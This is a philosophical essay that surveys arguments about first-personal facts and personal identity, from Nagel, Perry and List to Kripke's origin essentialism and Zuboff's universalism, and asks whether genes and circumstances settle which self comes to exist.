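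Nagel's description leaves out indexicals, which are words such as "I", "here" and "now" whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. Nagel uses "I'm Thomas Nagel" to mean that the center of his own world is this one person. A man who says the same words to a stranger is just giving his name, and someone else could give that information without using "I". If Nagel's claim states a fact, it is a first-personal fact, which someone can state only from a single subject's point of view.

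Nagel still accepted physicalism. In the same paper, he wrote that it "repels me although I am persuaded of its truth" (quoted in Tümkaya, 2021). He returned to the puzzle in his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*, where he asked what kind of fact it is, "if it is a fact", that he is Thomas Nagel.

Priest (2024), in *The Problem of Being Someone*, is sure that there is such a fact and that science can't explain it. Genes, upbringing and brain states explain why a particular human being is the way it is, but Priest says they don't help explain why that human being is you. If everyone looked and thought exactly alike, you might mistake any two of them for each other, but you would never mistake one of them for yourself, because you would be looking out from one body and seeing the others in front of you.

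A room of identical security cameras would have the same asymmetry, since each camera would film the others but not itself. Explaining this requires no special property. Priest would answer that this explains why every person sees the world from one place, but not why one of those places is yours. Philosophers disagree about whether anything is left to explain.

### The shopper with the torn sack

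Thoughts about oneself affect action in a way that other thoughts don't. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each trip around the counter. Finally Perry realized that he was the shopper he was trying to catch, so he stopped and rearranged the torn sack in his cart.

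Perry had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped when he came to believe "I am making a mess". If we replace "I" with a name, the belief alone no longer explains why he stopped. "I came to believe that John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which contains "I" again. Replacing "I" with "he" and pointing doesn't work either. If Perry had seen himself in a mirror and taken the reflection for another shopper, he could have pointed and truly said "He is making a mess", but he would have sped up.

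The same thing happens with times and places. A professor knows all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but he stays in his office until he realizes that it starts *now*. Two lost hikers can agree with every sentence in their guidebook and still disagree about which lake they are standing beside.

Perry separates what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Once he has seen his mistake in the supermarket, he and a clerk who is watching him believe the same thing about the same man. But Perry is in the state that leads people to say "I am making a mess" and look in their carts, and the clerk isn't. Many other shoppers have been in that state too, though each of them believed something about a different person. So Perry doesn't think the example gives anyone a reason to believe in special facts that only one person can express, though he admits that he has no knockdown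 argument against them.

Perry developed this idea from David Kaplan's work on indexicals, which he summarizes in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022). Kaplan distinguished the character of an indexical, which is the fixed rule for its use, from its content, which is the thing it refers to on a particular occasion. The rule for "I" is that it refers to the speaker. When Perry says "I'm from Nebraska", he says something true about himself, but most other people who say it say something false about themselves. On this view, Nagel's sentence "I am Thomas Nagel" expresses an ordinary fact about Nagel. The complete description already includes that fact and lacks only his way of expressing it.

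Perry also gives naturalists a reason to expect such states. Someone who sees a mug of beer in front of him can reach out and drink it without knowing his own name. The same movement works for anyone with an arm and a mug within reach, so the same design could have evolved in millions of creatures in different places without any of them needing an inner word for "I".

This does not rule out first-personal facts, but it removes one reason to believe in them, because we no longer need them to explain what the shopper did.

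### A twin on a distant Earth

Himma (2010), in *Explaining why this body gives rise to me qua subject*, starts from bodies instead of words. In the thought experiment, your twin lives billions of light years away, on a planet exactly like Earth with a sun exactly like ours. You and your twin have had exactly similar lives, down to the random fluctuations of heat around you, and have always made the same choices. Himma's argument runs roughly as follows.

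1. Your body gives rise to you, and your twin's body gives rise to someone else.
2. There is no relevant difference between the two brains.
3. So nothing about your brain explains why it gives rise to you and not to your twin.
4. If mental facts supervened on physical facts, something physical would explain this.
5. So mental facts don't supervene on physical facts.

A soul could be what distinguishes you from your twin, because you would have different souls. Himma concludes that the existence of souls is better supported than any form of physicalism that accepts conscious subjects but doesn't reduce them to something else. He doesn't expect his argument to be a problem for physicalists who deny that there are any conscious subjects.

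Step 4 is the weak step. Suppose two exactly similar tables stand in exactly similar kitchens, one on each planet. One is this table and the other isn't, yet nobody thinks a complete account of the wood leaves something out. There are two tables because there are two lots of wood. Similarly, a physicalist can say there are two subjects because there are two brains. Supervenience requires exactly similar brains in exactly similar surroundings to go with exactly similar minds, and the twins' minds are exactly similar.

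Himma holds that a person should be indifferent between two things that have the same qualities. (The converse doesn't hold, since someone can be indifferent between strawberry and chocolate ice cream.) You would have no reason to mind which of the two tables burned, but you would mind very much whether the fire burned you or your twin. On this principle, you and your twin must differ in some way that the tables don't.

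The principle is doubtful. A widow might refuse to exchange her wedding ring for her twin's, even though the rings and their histories are exactly alike, because she wants the one her own husband gave her. People care about particular things, and especially about themselves, whether or not those things have any special quality.

Himma also considers a quick dismissal of his question. A body counts as yours only if you are its subject, so of course your body gives rise to you. He accepts this but thinks the particular body you have might not have been yours. Similarly, every bachelor must be unmarried, but any particular bachelor might have married. This is a good reply, but a physicalist who thinks you are this living human being, with this origin, will deny that it could have existed without being you, and the story of the twins gives no reason to think otherwise. Himma acknowledges that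 Jaegwon Kim, Chalmers and others who commented on the argument did not find it compelling.

Souls don't clearly help either. If two brains can be exactly alike, so can two souls, and we can still ask why one soul is you and the other is your twin. A dualist could reply that your soul is you, rather than something that gives rise to you, so there is nothing to explain. But a physicalist can likewise say that you are a living human being, and that there is nothing more to explain. Priest answers that you are a soul created by God. But if God made two souls exactly alike, it's hard to see what more God could do to one of them to make it you.

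Nagel saw this difficulty in 1965. He suggests, in a passage that List quotes, that a non-physical substance seems a safe candidate for the self only because people are so busy rejecting the body as the self that they don't ask whether the same objections apply to the soul.

### List's first-personal argument

List has turned Nagel's puzzle into a general argument that doesn't need twins.

1. Some facts about experience are first-personal.
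2. Physical facts, as people usually understand them, are third-personal, which means that they are the same from every point of view.
3. First-personal facts don't supervene on third-personal ones.
4. So some facts about experience don't supervene on physical facts, and physicalism is false.

Premise 2 looks fairly safe. Scientists first stopped treating the Earth as the center of the universe and later gave up a privileged frame of reference, so their picture of the world depends less and less on where the observer stands. List mentions a few exceptions, such as QBism, an interpretation of quantum mechanics that puts the observer at the center, but textbooks don't normally teach physics this way.

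List supports premise 3 with an example from David Lewis. Two gods know every third-personal fact about their world, including that one of them lives on mountain A and the other on mountain B, but neither knows which of the two he is. The third-personal facts are the same for both gods, so neither can work out from them which god he is.

We test whether Lewis's picture supervenes on its printed dots by comparing two pages, but the two gods in this example live in one world. They are more like two people looking at a single page from opposite sides of a table, where one sees a 6 and the other sees a 9 in the same dots. If "it's a 6" and "it's a 9" both state facts, each of which holds from one side only, then the dots don't fix them and premise 3 is true. But perhaps the only fact here is that the figure is a 6 from the north side and a 9 from the south side, and the dots do fix that. So the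 argument depends mainly on premise 1, that there are first-personal facts.

Philosophers who follow Kaplan can reject premise 1. They take List's "I am seeing a tomato" to state the same fact as someone else's "Christian is seeing a tomato". List answers with Chalmers's remark that even if "I am David Chalmers" doesn't state an objective fact about the world, it states a fact about "the world as I find it", which is the world that needs explaining. List also quotes the philosopher Giovanni Merlo, who says that if he wrote a book called *The World As I Found It*, Giovanni would be its main character. For Merlo, a book of the world would be incomplete if it didn't mention that Giovanni was special.

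But everyone could write such a book. A complete library would hold Giovanni's book, centered on Giovanni, and Christian's, centered on Christian, and its catalog would list each book's author. A reader with amnesia still couldn't tell from the catalog which book was his own. List thinks this reader is missing a fact, but the reader may only lack a way to connect himself with facts he already has.

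### The trouble for dualists

If List's argument works, it also counts against standard forms of dualism. Chalmers adds experiences to the physical things, and other dualists add souls, but someone looking at the world from outside could still list everything they posit. That list, like the physicalist's, would leave out which subject is me. So List's argument, unlike Himma's, gives no reason to prefer a theory with souls to physicalism.

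The philosopher Benj Hellie asks why, of all the subjects there are, "the Hellie-subject" is him. He calls this the vertiginous question. Suppose Hellie has a pain in his right arm and Chalmers has one in his left. A dualist can list both pains and say who has which, but Hellie still wants to know why the pain in the right arm is the one he feels.

The obvious answer is that Hellie is the one asking, and Hellie feels Hellie's pain. Someone who finds this too easy can say it is a brute fact that I am this person. List agrees that the question may have no satisfactory answer, but he points out that a brute fact is still a fact, and that third-personal theories have no place for it. The lack of an explanation would not by itself mean that naturalism leaves out any facts, but if List is right, naturalism does leave one out.

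### Four claims that can't all be true

Accepting first-personal facts has a price, which List himself has worked out. List (2023), in *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness*, sets out four claims that each seem plausible:

1. For every conscious subject, there are first-personal facts. List calls this first-person realism.
2. There is more than one conscious subject.
3. All the facts in any one world can hold together.
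4. There is only one world.

Suppose Anna's whole state of mind right now is X and Ben's is Y. If the first two claims are true, "I am in X" states a fact for Anna and "I am in Y" states a fact for Ben. But no subject could be in both states at once, so there is no point of view from which both facts hold. Either both facts belong to the same world, which then contains facts that can't hold together, or there is more than one world.

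There would be no conflict if the only facts were that Anna is in X and Ben is in Y. A reviewer of List's paper suggested avoiding the conflict another way, by saying that "I am in X" is true from Anna's point of view and "I am in Y" is true from Ben's. List replies that these are third-personal facts too, because they hold from every point of view. Anna couldn't use them to work out that she was in X unless she already knew she was Anna. The reviewer's suggestion is like saying that a figure on a page is a 6 from one side and a 9 from the other. It removes the conflict by leaving out first-personal facts.

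Any three of the four claims are consistent, so there are four ways out.

| Claim to reject | What follows |
|---|---|
| There are first-personal facts. | Facts are the same from every point of view, and people only think of them in different ways. Most physicalists and dualists are committed to this. |
| There is more than one conscious subject. | Only one subject's experiences are really present. Caspar Hare defends a view like this, called egocentric presentism. |
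| All the facts in a world can hold together. | Reality consists of fragments that are each coherent but don't fit together. Kit Fine described this view without endorsing it. |
| There is only one world. | Each subject has a separate subjective world. List tentatively prefers this view. |

Hare cheerfully accepts the consequences of his view. He finds it amazing that sentient creatures lived and died for millions of years without any experience being present, until one unexceptional creature, Caspar Hare, came along and suddenly there were present experiences.

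Rejecting first-personal facts looks like the easiest of these options to accept, because few people would have felt a need for such facts before reading Nagel. Each of the others requires denying that other people have experiences, that the world is coherent, or that we all share one world.

Lynne Rudder Baker thought the loss was more serious. In a 2013 book, she argued that naturalists take the world to be impersonal, containing only individuals and properties that can be described without the word "I". She asked how such a "centerless world" could include the fact that a particular person is her, and concluded that some first-person facts can't be reduced to impersonal ones. But she then has to reject one of the other three claims, and List isn't sure which she would choose. Naturalists can also accommodate the ability to think of oneself as "I", since Perry has explained what that ability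 does. Baker's view requires properties that can be expressed only in the first person, and the ability alone doesn't show that there are any.

### Is my point of view special?

In *Eight Arguments for First-Person Realism*, Builes collects reasons for accepting first-personal facts despite the drawbacks. He uses the name "first-person realism" for the view that one's own point of view is special in some way, though only from that point of view. This view is broader than List's. Builes compares it to the view that the present moment is special. Someone who holds that view doesn't expect this moment to still be special tomorrow.

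In one of Builes's examples, a patient called David wakes in a hospital with no memory of who he is. He hears over the intercom that there are two patients, David and Bob, and that Bob will have a very painful operation at noon. At noon nothing hurts, and he thinks "Thank goodness I'm David!" He already knew that Bob would have the operation and David wouldn't, so Builes suggests that he is thankful for a first-personal fact. Perry's distinction offers another explanation. David is thankful that David has escaped, but until noon he couldn't think of this as his own escape. The professor who jumped up at noon hadn't learned anything new about the schedule either.

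A better argument uses the twin planets again. Castor and Pollux are exactly alike, and the universe contains nothing else. One of them is about to cease to exist. Some philosophers say that there is only one possibility, which we can describe in two ways, because the result would be qualitatively the same whichever planet disappeared. But suppose that you live on one planet and your twin lives on the other. Now there seem to be two possibilities, one in which you live and one in which you die, and you care very much which happens. First-person realists can explain the difference. If your experiences have a special status, experiences with that status will remain in only one of the two outcomes.

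A physicalist can explain the example more simply by saying that there were two possibilities from the start. Castor and Pollux are different planets, and which one survives is a physical matter. Putting people on them only gives someone a reason to care. The physicalist doesn't have to accept first-personal facts, but she does have to give up the principle that any two possibilities must differ in quality, which some philosophers think they need to make sense of general relativity.

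Builes also describes an operation in which surgeons put half of David's brain into a body in a red room and the other half into a body in a blue room. Seen from outside, David doesn't seem to survive, because he can't be in both rooms and it would be arbitrary to pick one. But when Builes imagines going to sleep before the operation, he can conceive of waking up in the red room, waking up in the blue room, or never waking up. So what can happen to "me" seems to differ from what can happen to David. This is weak evidence, because imagining waking up in a red room may only be imagining what it would be like for someone to wake up there, and that person need not be me.

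Builes's most general argument challenges dualists such as Chalmers. If experience must be something extra because nobody can deduce it from the physical facts, then the same should hold for "I am David", which nobody can deduce from the third-personal facts. Chalmers makes an exception for facts about who one is, on the grounds that we can explain why even a wholly objective world would have indexical truths that nobody could deduce. Builes replies that an objective description would let us deduce that David says "I exist" and speaks truly, but not that *I* exist.

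Builes is right about what we could deduce, but Papineau's example of "today is Tuesday" works the same way, and a history can omit which day is today without leaving out a day. (Some philosophers of time think such a history does leave out a fact about which moment is really present, and Builes borrows one of their arguments for the hospital example.) If physicalists are right about "I", the comparison even helps them, because it shows that people can be unable to deduce something from a complete inventory. However, physicalists can explain why nobody can deduce who they are from an objective description, whereas nobody has explained in the same way why the firing of C-fibers should hurt.

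Anyone can use Builes's arguments to show that their own point of view is special. If Builes's and Hellie's points of view are each special from their own perspective, it's hard to say what being special adds to being somebody's point of view. Builes mentions a related worry about the views that List and Fine describe, which treat all subjects alike and so may fail to capture the sense in which I am special without qualification.

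### Is there anything left to explain?

In *A Passion for the Beyond*, a London Review of Books review of Nagel's *The View from Nowhere*, Bernard Williams examined Nagel's claim that there is more to reality than objective reality. He pointed out that, for Nagel, objectivity is a style of understanding that describes a point of view from outside it, not a way in which some things exist and others don't. An objective account can therefore cover every point of view without taking any of them. If so, the absence of "I" from the account reflects how it describes people and doesn't show that anyone has been left out.

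Stalnaker (2007), in *On Thomas Nagel's Objective Self*, thinks that answering Nagel takes both an account of how words like "I" work and some metaphysics to explain where a subjective point of view belongs in an objective world. He tries to provide that metaphysics, then considers whether the same approach can account for what people know about how their experiences feel. This is a much harder test, because the rule for "I" explains why Nagel's "I" refers to Nagel but not why being Nagel feels like anything. Chalmers thinks the fact that I am this person is "thin" compared with the facts about experience, and that physicalists could accept it with far less revision of their view.

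The question "Why am I this person and not someone else?" also assumes that I could have been someone else, just as asking why a pot is boiling and not simmering assumes that it could have been simmering. If selves existed before their bodies, the self that came to this body might have gone to Cleopatra's instead, and the answer would be whatever determined which self went where. But physicalists don't believe in selves like that, and dualists don't have to either. Without them, "I" just refers to the person asking, and the question becomes why that person is that person. It then has a trivial answer or none at all, like the question of why today isn't some other day.

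Many people feel that this reply misses what they meant. They are right that "I am this person" can tell someone something new. A woman with amnesia who finds out that she is Anna has learned something that may change what she does for the rest of her life. But she has learned which of the existing people she is, and she can learn that without supposing that she might have been someone else.

One can also ask why this human being came to exist rather than a different one. In this case, the alternative was a real possibility, and biologists can say a good deal about the answer.

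## Do genes and circumstances settle which self comes to exist?

Suppose Anna asks why she is this self. A naturalist can answer that a particular egg and sperm met at a certain place and time, and an organism grew from them. Anna is that organism. If another sperm had reached the egg first, her parents would have had a different child.

Genes and circumstances settle which self comes to exist only if two claims are true. The first is that Anna could not have come from a different egg and sperm. The second is that this egg and sperm, in these circumstances, were bound to produce Anna and not someone else. Philosophers have argued mostly about the first claim.

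### The Queen and the Trumans

In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), based on lectures he gave in 1970, Saul Kripke asked whether Queen Elizabeth II could have been the daughter of Mr. and Mrs. Truman. People could discover that she was, perhaps from a news report that the royal family had secretly adopted her. But if she really was the child of the king and queen, Kripke argued, she could not have been the Trumans' child. The Trumans might have had a daughter who looked just like her, and who even became Queen of England, but that would have been another woman. Philosophers call this view origin essentialism. It holds that a thing could not have come from an entirely different origin.

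Elizabeth's later life could have gone very differently. If someone had swapped her with another baby, she might have grown up poor. Kripke suggested that when we ask what might have happened to someone, we normally take the actual history of the world up to some moment and imagine events going differently from then on. That moment can come before the person exists. Kripke himself might have been deformed if something had damaged the fertilized egg he came from. But it is hard to find a moment after which events could have gone differently so that Elizabeth was born to the Trumans.

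This helps explain why origin essentialism is attractive, but it doesn't prove it. Kripke sketched something closer to a proof in a footnote about tables:

1. A carpenter makes table B from one block of wood. She could also have made a second table, D, from a separate block.
2. If she had made both, B and D would have been two different tables.
3. Two different things could not have been one and the same thing.
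4. So if she had used only the second block, she would have made D, and not B.

The last step assumes that the second block would have become the same table, D, whether or not she also made B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Origin Essentialism* describes several attempts to turn this assumption into a general rule. The rule "same wood, same table" fails because a block that became a pedestal table might have become a folding table instead. "Same wood and same design, same table" also fails, because an owner might replace every piece of a table over the years, and a carpenter might then build a second table of the same design from the discarded pieces.

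Defenders can reply that being the first or second such table is also essential to each table, but that is less obvious than the claim they set out to prove. *No route to origin essentialism?* finds a crucial flaw in a more recent argument that doesn't use any such rule. So origin essentialism rests mainly on intuition, and Kripke expected that many people wouldn't share it, at least at first. The intuition is fairly strong about people, because the Trumans' imaginary daughter is connected to Elizabeth only by resemblance, which isn't enough to make them the same person.

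### Conceived a month later

Derek Parfit argued in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* that the timing of conception affects who comes to exist. If Anna's parents had waited more than a month to conceive a child, the child would have come from a different egg, so Anna would never have existed. Parfit asked how many people could truly say they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways. Railways affected who met whom and when couples were at home together, so after a few generations probably very few people could.

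Parfit's claim is weaker than Kripke's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Essential vs. Accidental Properties* describes a house that burns down because Ed lights a cigarette. Without the cigarette, the house would not have burned down, but it *could* have burned down some other way. Similarly, Anna would not have existed if her parents had waited, but perhaps she could have. A clinic might have frozen the same egg and sperm and combined them ten years later, and origin essentialism allows that the resulting child would have been Anna. The date of conception matters mostly because it affects which cells meet.

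This helps with a disagreement that often comes up outside academic philosophy. In the internet forum post *The Necessity of Genetic Components in Personal Identity*, schopenhauer1 (2023) argued that a child conceived even a second earlier or later from different cells would have been someone else. Another user found it absurd that five minutes could make such a difference. The delay wouldn't matter if the same sperm still reached the egg, but a different sperm almost certainly would have.

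### Seventy trillion children

Most human cells contain 23 pairs of chromosomes, and each egg or sperm receives one chromosome from each pair. Each parent can therefore pass on any of 2²³, or about 8.4 million, combinations. Any of the mother's can join any of the father's, which gives about 70 trillion possible combinations for one couple's children, more than 8,000 times the number of people now alive. The true number is far larger because the two chromosomes in a pair swap segments before they separate, a process called crossing over.

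Anna's parents could have had a child with any of 70 trillion genomes. That would also be the number of possible selves only if people with the same genome were always the same person, and if any change to the genome would have made a different person.

Identical twins show that having the same genome is not enough to be the same person. They start with the same genes, but one can have a headache while the other feels fine. It is also doubtful that every genetic change would have made a different person. Children are typically born with dozens of new mutations. If the egg Anna came from had differed by one letter of DNA, it would be odd to say that her parents would have had somebody else. Kripke also allows for this in his remark about the damaged egg.

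The numbers can also help separate a genome from the cell that carries it. Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, puts the number of sperm competing at a conception at 200 million. Without crossing over, about 24 of those sperm would carry any given combination of the father's chromosomes. If genes make the self, Anna would still have existed if one of the other 23 sperm with her combination had fertilized the egg. According to a strict origin essentialist, her parents would instead have had a different girl exactly like her, a sort of twin. Because of crossing over, such matches almost never happen, but a naturalist still has to decide what to say about this case.

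### This cell, here

Most naturalists would add local conditions to the genes, such as which cell a person grew from, what matter that cell contained, and where and when it began to grow. These conditions easily distinguish people who actually exist. Identical twins grow from different groups of cells after their embryo splits. A clone of Anna would share her genes but start life years later, from a different egg. Even the twin Himma imagines on a distant planet has a body made of different matter.

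Local conditions help less with people who might have existed. Anna's embryo could have split, and Zuboff asks which twin she would then have been. She couldn't have been both, because they would have been two people. Nothing about the split favors one over the other. It seems wrong to say she would have been neither, because if half the cells had died instead, the other half would presumably have grown into Anna.

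Anna's origin can't settle which twin, if either, would have been her, since both would have come from the egg and sperm she came from. Origin essentialism gives a necessary condition for her existence but not a sufficient one.

If Anna's embryo had split into twins, it is probably better to accept that there is no answer to which twin would have been her. Similarly, when a chess club splits into two, its members may know everything that happened and still be unable to say which is the original club, because there is nothing more to know. A naturalist might instead say that Anna began only when her embryo could no longer split, about two weeks after conception. That fits the biology, but it doesn't settle which twin would have been her.

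Zuboff insists that the question of whether *you* would have existed must have an answer, and many people will feel the same way. But believing in souls raises the same problem again, because we could then ask which twin would have received Anna's soul. A dualist can say that there is a fact about this, but can't say how anyone would find it out.

### A tripod called Troy

Kripke said only that the Queen could not have come from a *totally* different egg and sperm. If small differences are possible, they can add up to a large one. Yagisawa's *S4 to 5D* (2017) compares the resulting argument to the ancient puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap.

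The philosopher Nathan Salmón explains this problem in *Modal paradox II* (2021) with a tripod called Troy, which a carpenter built from legs 1, 2 and 3. He assumes that any such tripod could have had one different leg, but not two.

1. Troy could have had legs 2, 3 and 4, because only one of these is different.
2. If Troy had had legs 2, 3 and 4, it could have had legs 3, 4 and 5 instead, because again only one would be different.
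3. But Troy could not have had legs 3, 4 and 5, because two of them are different from the actual ones.

So it could have been possible for Troy to have legs 3, 4 and 5, although it isn't possible. The standard logic of possibility rules this out, because it treats whatever could have been possible as possible. We can make the same argument about the molecules in a fertilized egg. By changing one molecule at a time, we could get from the matter that became Anna to the matter that became her neighbor Ben.

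Salmón gives up the standard logic. *Rethinking Origin Essentialism* agrees that anyone who allows small differences in origin has to do this, and counts it as a drawback. David Lewis objected that Salmón was ignoring inconvenient possibilities, and that if there is a possible world in which Troy has legs 3, 4 and 5, it should count. In *The Logic of What Might Have Been* (1989), Salmón replied that some ways for a world to be are not ways our world might have been, such as a "world" in which he was a Visa credit card account. Other philosophers keep the standard logic and say that it is vague how different Troy's origin could have been, just as it is vague how many grains make a heap.

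A related puzzle, the four worlds paradox, is more worrying for a physicalist. The carpenter could instead have built a tripod from legs 3, 4 and 5. That tripod couldn't have been Troy, so we can call it Tess. Tess could also have had one different leg.

| World | Legs | Which tripod is it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | Troy |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | Tess |
| C | 2, 3, 4 | Troy |
| D | 2, 3, 4 | Tess |

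Worlds C and D can be alike down to the last splinter, except that one contains Troy and the other contains Tess. If the same is true of fertilized eggs, two worlds could match in every physical detail, yet Anna would exist in one and someone else in the other, so the physical facts would not determine who exists.

Robertson (1998), in *Possibilities and the Arguments for Origin Essentialism*, uses the intuition that origins can vary slightly against Salmon's own argument for origin essentialism. That argument depends on the rule that the same materials and design always make the same thing. But if Troy and Tess could each have had legs 2, 3 and 4, the rule implies that Troy and Tess are the same thing.

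This paradox gives no support to souls, because it arises for tripods. Physicalists can also resolve it in several ways. Someone who accepts Salmón's logic can say that, if Troy is the actual tripod, world D is only possibly possible. Lewis's solution was more radical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transworld Identity*, he held that each individual exists in only one world, but that similar individuals in other worlds are its counterparts. On this view, a tripod with legs 2, 3 and 4 can be a counterpart of both Troy and Tess, and there is no further fact about which of them it is.

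Lewis's view suits naturalists and explains why there may be no answer about Anna and the twins. But on this view, "I might have been a twin" means only that someone sufficiently like me is a twin, and many people think they mean more than that when they say it.

### Why does Thom have blue eyes?

The same issue arises in the philosophy of biology. Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, imagines a woman called Rose who only dates people with blue eyes. Her taste explains why all her partners have blue eyes, but not why her current partner, Thom, has blue eyes rather than brown ones, since he had them before he met her.

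In 1984 Elliott Sober argued that natural selection is like Rose. He said selection can explain why a population consists of long-necked giraffes, but not why any particular giraffe has a long neck. Critics, including Karen Neander, answered that Rose chooses among people who already exist, whereas natural selection affects which animals get to have offspring. If selection had favored short necks, the same giraffe might have had short-necked parents. Sober's defenders rely on origin essentialism when they reply that a giraffe with different parents would have been a different giraffe.

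Sober's critics often complained that he, unlike them, needed a metaphysical theory. Helgeson (2015) argues in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection* that both sides need one. Helgeson gives the example of taking the subway to work and arriving at 9:00 rather than 9:30. The subway explains the earlier arrival because the same person would have arrived at 9:30 on foot.

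Suppose someone in Helgeson's position instead explains that he arrived at 9:00 rather than 9:30 because he woke up that morning. Asked what would have happened if he had died in the night, he points to security footage of his colleague Charlotte arriving at 9:30 and says "That's me." Nobody would accept this. To decide whether someone in an imagined history is him, we usually trace that person back to the moment when the imagined history split from the real one and check that they were the same person then. Charlotte fails this test because she and he were already different people that night. But if the histories split before anyone involved was conceived, there is nobody to trace back to, and we need another rule.

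To ask "Why am I this person and not someone else?", we also need a rule for which imaginable person with a different origin would have been me. Origin essentialists say that no such person would have been me, so I couldn't have been someone else. Critics who complain that genes don't explain why I am not the Trumans' child need a rule under which I could have been that child. They can't base it on my body, memories or character, because that child might have shared none of them.

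### Three questions in one

When people ask why they are this self, they may be asking any of these questions:

- **The organism.** Why does this human being exist, and not a different one?
- **The person.** Why does this human being have this character, these abilities and these memories?
- **The point of view.** Why is this human being's point of view mine?

The naturalist answers the question about the organism well. This egg met this sperm because of who Anna's parents were, what they did and when. There are borderline cases, such as embryo splitting, but every kind of object has them. The naturalist answers the question about the person only in part. Genes and early conditions affect what someone is like, but so does everything that happens later, and researchers have to measure how much each contributes.

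Whether genes and circumstances explain why a particular point of view is Anna's depends on what Anna is. Animalism, which Madden discusses at length in *Personal Identity and the Self* (2024), is the view that each of us is a biological organism. If Anna is an organism, then asking why that organism's point of view is hers is asking why an organism has its own point of view and not another's. The question of why it has a point of view at all is the hard problem of consciousness.

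Animalism isn't true by definition. Madden imagines finding out that we are Martians in a virtual reality machine that simulates human life on Earth, in which case we would have been wrong about what we are. In a well-known objection to animalism, surgeons move Anna's brain into another body. Many people think she would go with it and leave most of the organism behind. A naturalist who agrees could say that Anna is a brain, or whatever a brain sustains. Her origin would still be the egg and sperm that the brain grew from.

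Priest thinks none of this bears on the question about the point of view, and he offers a reason to deny that you are a human being. He argues that you are inside this human being, looking out of it, and that a thing inside something is not necessarily that thing. A person looking out of a house isn't the house, but an owl looks out through its own eyes, and nobody concludes that something else is inside the owl. Priest explains that by "inside" he means only that you view the world from this human being, but an organism can do that too.

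In *Experiences And Generators*, Edralis makes the critics' idea more precise by distinguishing which brain produces an experience from whose experience it is. Edralis suggests that if surgeons fused my brain with yours, the resulting brain might produce two experiences with exactly the same content, one mine and the other yours, and considers it conceivable that even a single ordinary brain state does this. If so, your brain could now be producing somebody else's experience, exactly like your own, and neither of you could ever notice. This possibility is a good reason to be suspicious of the idea that "mine" names an extra property, though it doesn't refute it, because the property would make no difference to what anyone thinks, feels or remembers.

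### A thousand coins

Zuboff thinks the odds of our own conceptions prove the ordinary view wrong. On that view, you exist only because one particular sperm, out of about 200 million, fertilized the egg. The same had to happen when each of your parents was conceived. Those three conceptions alone put the odds at about one in 8 × 10²⁴, and every earlier ancestor lowers them further.

Zuboff compares your situation to walking into a room and finding a thousand coins on the floor, all showing heads. One witness says somebody dropped a box of fair coins, and another says the coins all had two heads. If the witnesses seem equally reliable, you should believe the second, because fair coins would almost never land that way. In the same way, Zuboff says, you should reject the view that makes your existence nearly impossible and accept one on which it was guaranteed as long as anyone was conscious.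 Closer to Truth's *Zuboff's Universalism* calls the first view his "hard game" and the second his "easy game".

You have to be everybody to win the easy game. Zuboff believes there is only one subject, and that every experience anyone has is equally yours. Other people's experiences don't seem to be yours because they aren't connected to the ones you have now. He points to patients whose surgeons had cut the main link between the two halves of the brain. When researchers flashed the word "spoon" to the right half, a patient would say he had seen nothing, then pick out a spoon with his left hand. Zuboff argues a single person had both sets of experiences without being able to combine them.

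An obvious objection is that unlikely things happen all the time. Any particular order of a shuffled deck is very improbable, but nobody suspects cheating when it comes up. Zuboff replies that your conception, though just another outcome for everyone else, was special for you before it happened, like a roulette number you had already bet on.

Your existence can still be evidence even though you could never have noticed your own nonexistence. Zuboff imagines that your mother wakes you to collect a copy of *Huckleberry Finn* because one of your aunts has phoned the bookshop and found that it has one. Bold Aunt Bella would have asked whether the shop had any copy, while shy Aunt Tilly would have asked only whether the book nearest the phone was *Huckleberry Finn*. Since you are awake, the caller was probably Bella, even though you couldn't have noticed being left asleep.

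Zuboff is right about the aunts. But the sleeper exists whichever aunt phones, so it makes sense to ask how likely she was to wake up, whereas Anna didn't exist before her conception. If Anna is an organism, the chance that this organism would exist was tiny, and Zuboff's theory doesn't increase it. The chance that *somebody* would exist to wonder about it was high on either view. His theory explains her existence better only if "I" refers to something that could have existed in any organism, which a naturalist denies.

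The argument is more troubling for someone who thinks that she could have been born to other parents, or not at all, depending on which self went with which body. On her view, her existence depended on something like chance, and she needs to explain why she came to exist.

### A subject as a local process

Zuboff also has an argument that doesn't depend on odds. A mad scientist puts your brain at one end of a table and an exact duplicate at the other, and gives both the same stimulation. He swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the duplicate, and you seem to stay where you are. He swaps the remaining quarters one at a time, and each time you still seem to stay. But exchanging the two whole brains at once would have produced the same result, and in that case you would have moved. Zuboff found it implausible that how the brains were exchanged could make such a difference,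 so he concluded that you were at both ends of the table all along.

Goutos (2026), in *Perspectival Uniqueness, the Individuation of Consciousness*, holds that history makes the difference. On this view, a subject is the standpoint of one continuous physical process, so no self from elsewhere has to be paired with the process. When the scientist exchanges quarters, each process arguably continues at its own end of the table, but when he exchanges whole brains, the processes move with them. If a process splits in two, there are two subjects from then on.

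Goutos thinks genes can't explain why each point of view belongs to only one subject. A genome, like a fingerprint, is unique only because a match is very unlikely, whereas a vehicle identification number is unique because the rules forbid using it twice. Goutos argues that physical histories are unique in this stronger sense, since two separate things can't follow exactly the same path through space and time.

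This is an attractive way to complete the naturalist's answer because it treats selves much like whirlpools. A whirlpool is in one part of a river because the water is turning there, and nobody asks why it isn't the whirlpool downstream. But Goutos ties a subject to its *whole* history, which is too strict. If Anna had caught a different train yesterday, she would have taken a different path through space but still been Anna. It would be better to return to Kripke and say that a subject could not have begun as an entirely different process.

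A continuous history can explain why one subject isn't another but not why anything is a subject, since rocks have continuous histories too. Goutos admits that the theory doesn't explain why experience exists, and calls it a "modest property dualism" because it treats the first-person perspective as a non-physical property that necessarily accompanies a suitable physical system. Naturalists can accept the claim about histories without accepting this property because, according to Goutos, the property exerts no force on the brain and the history keeps one subject distinct from another.

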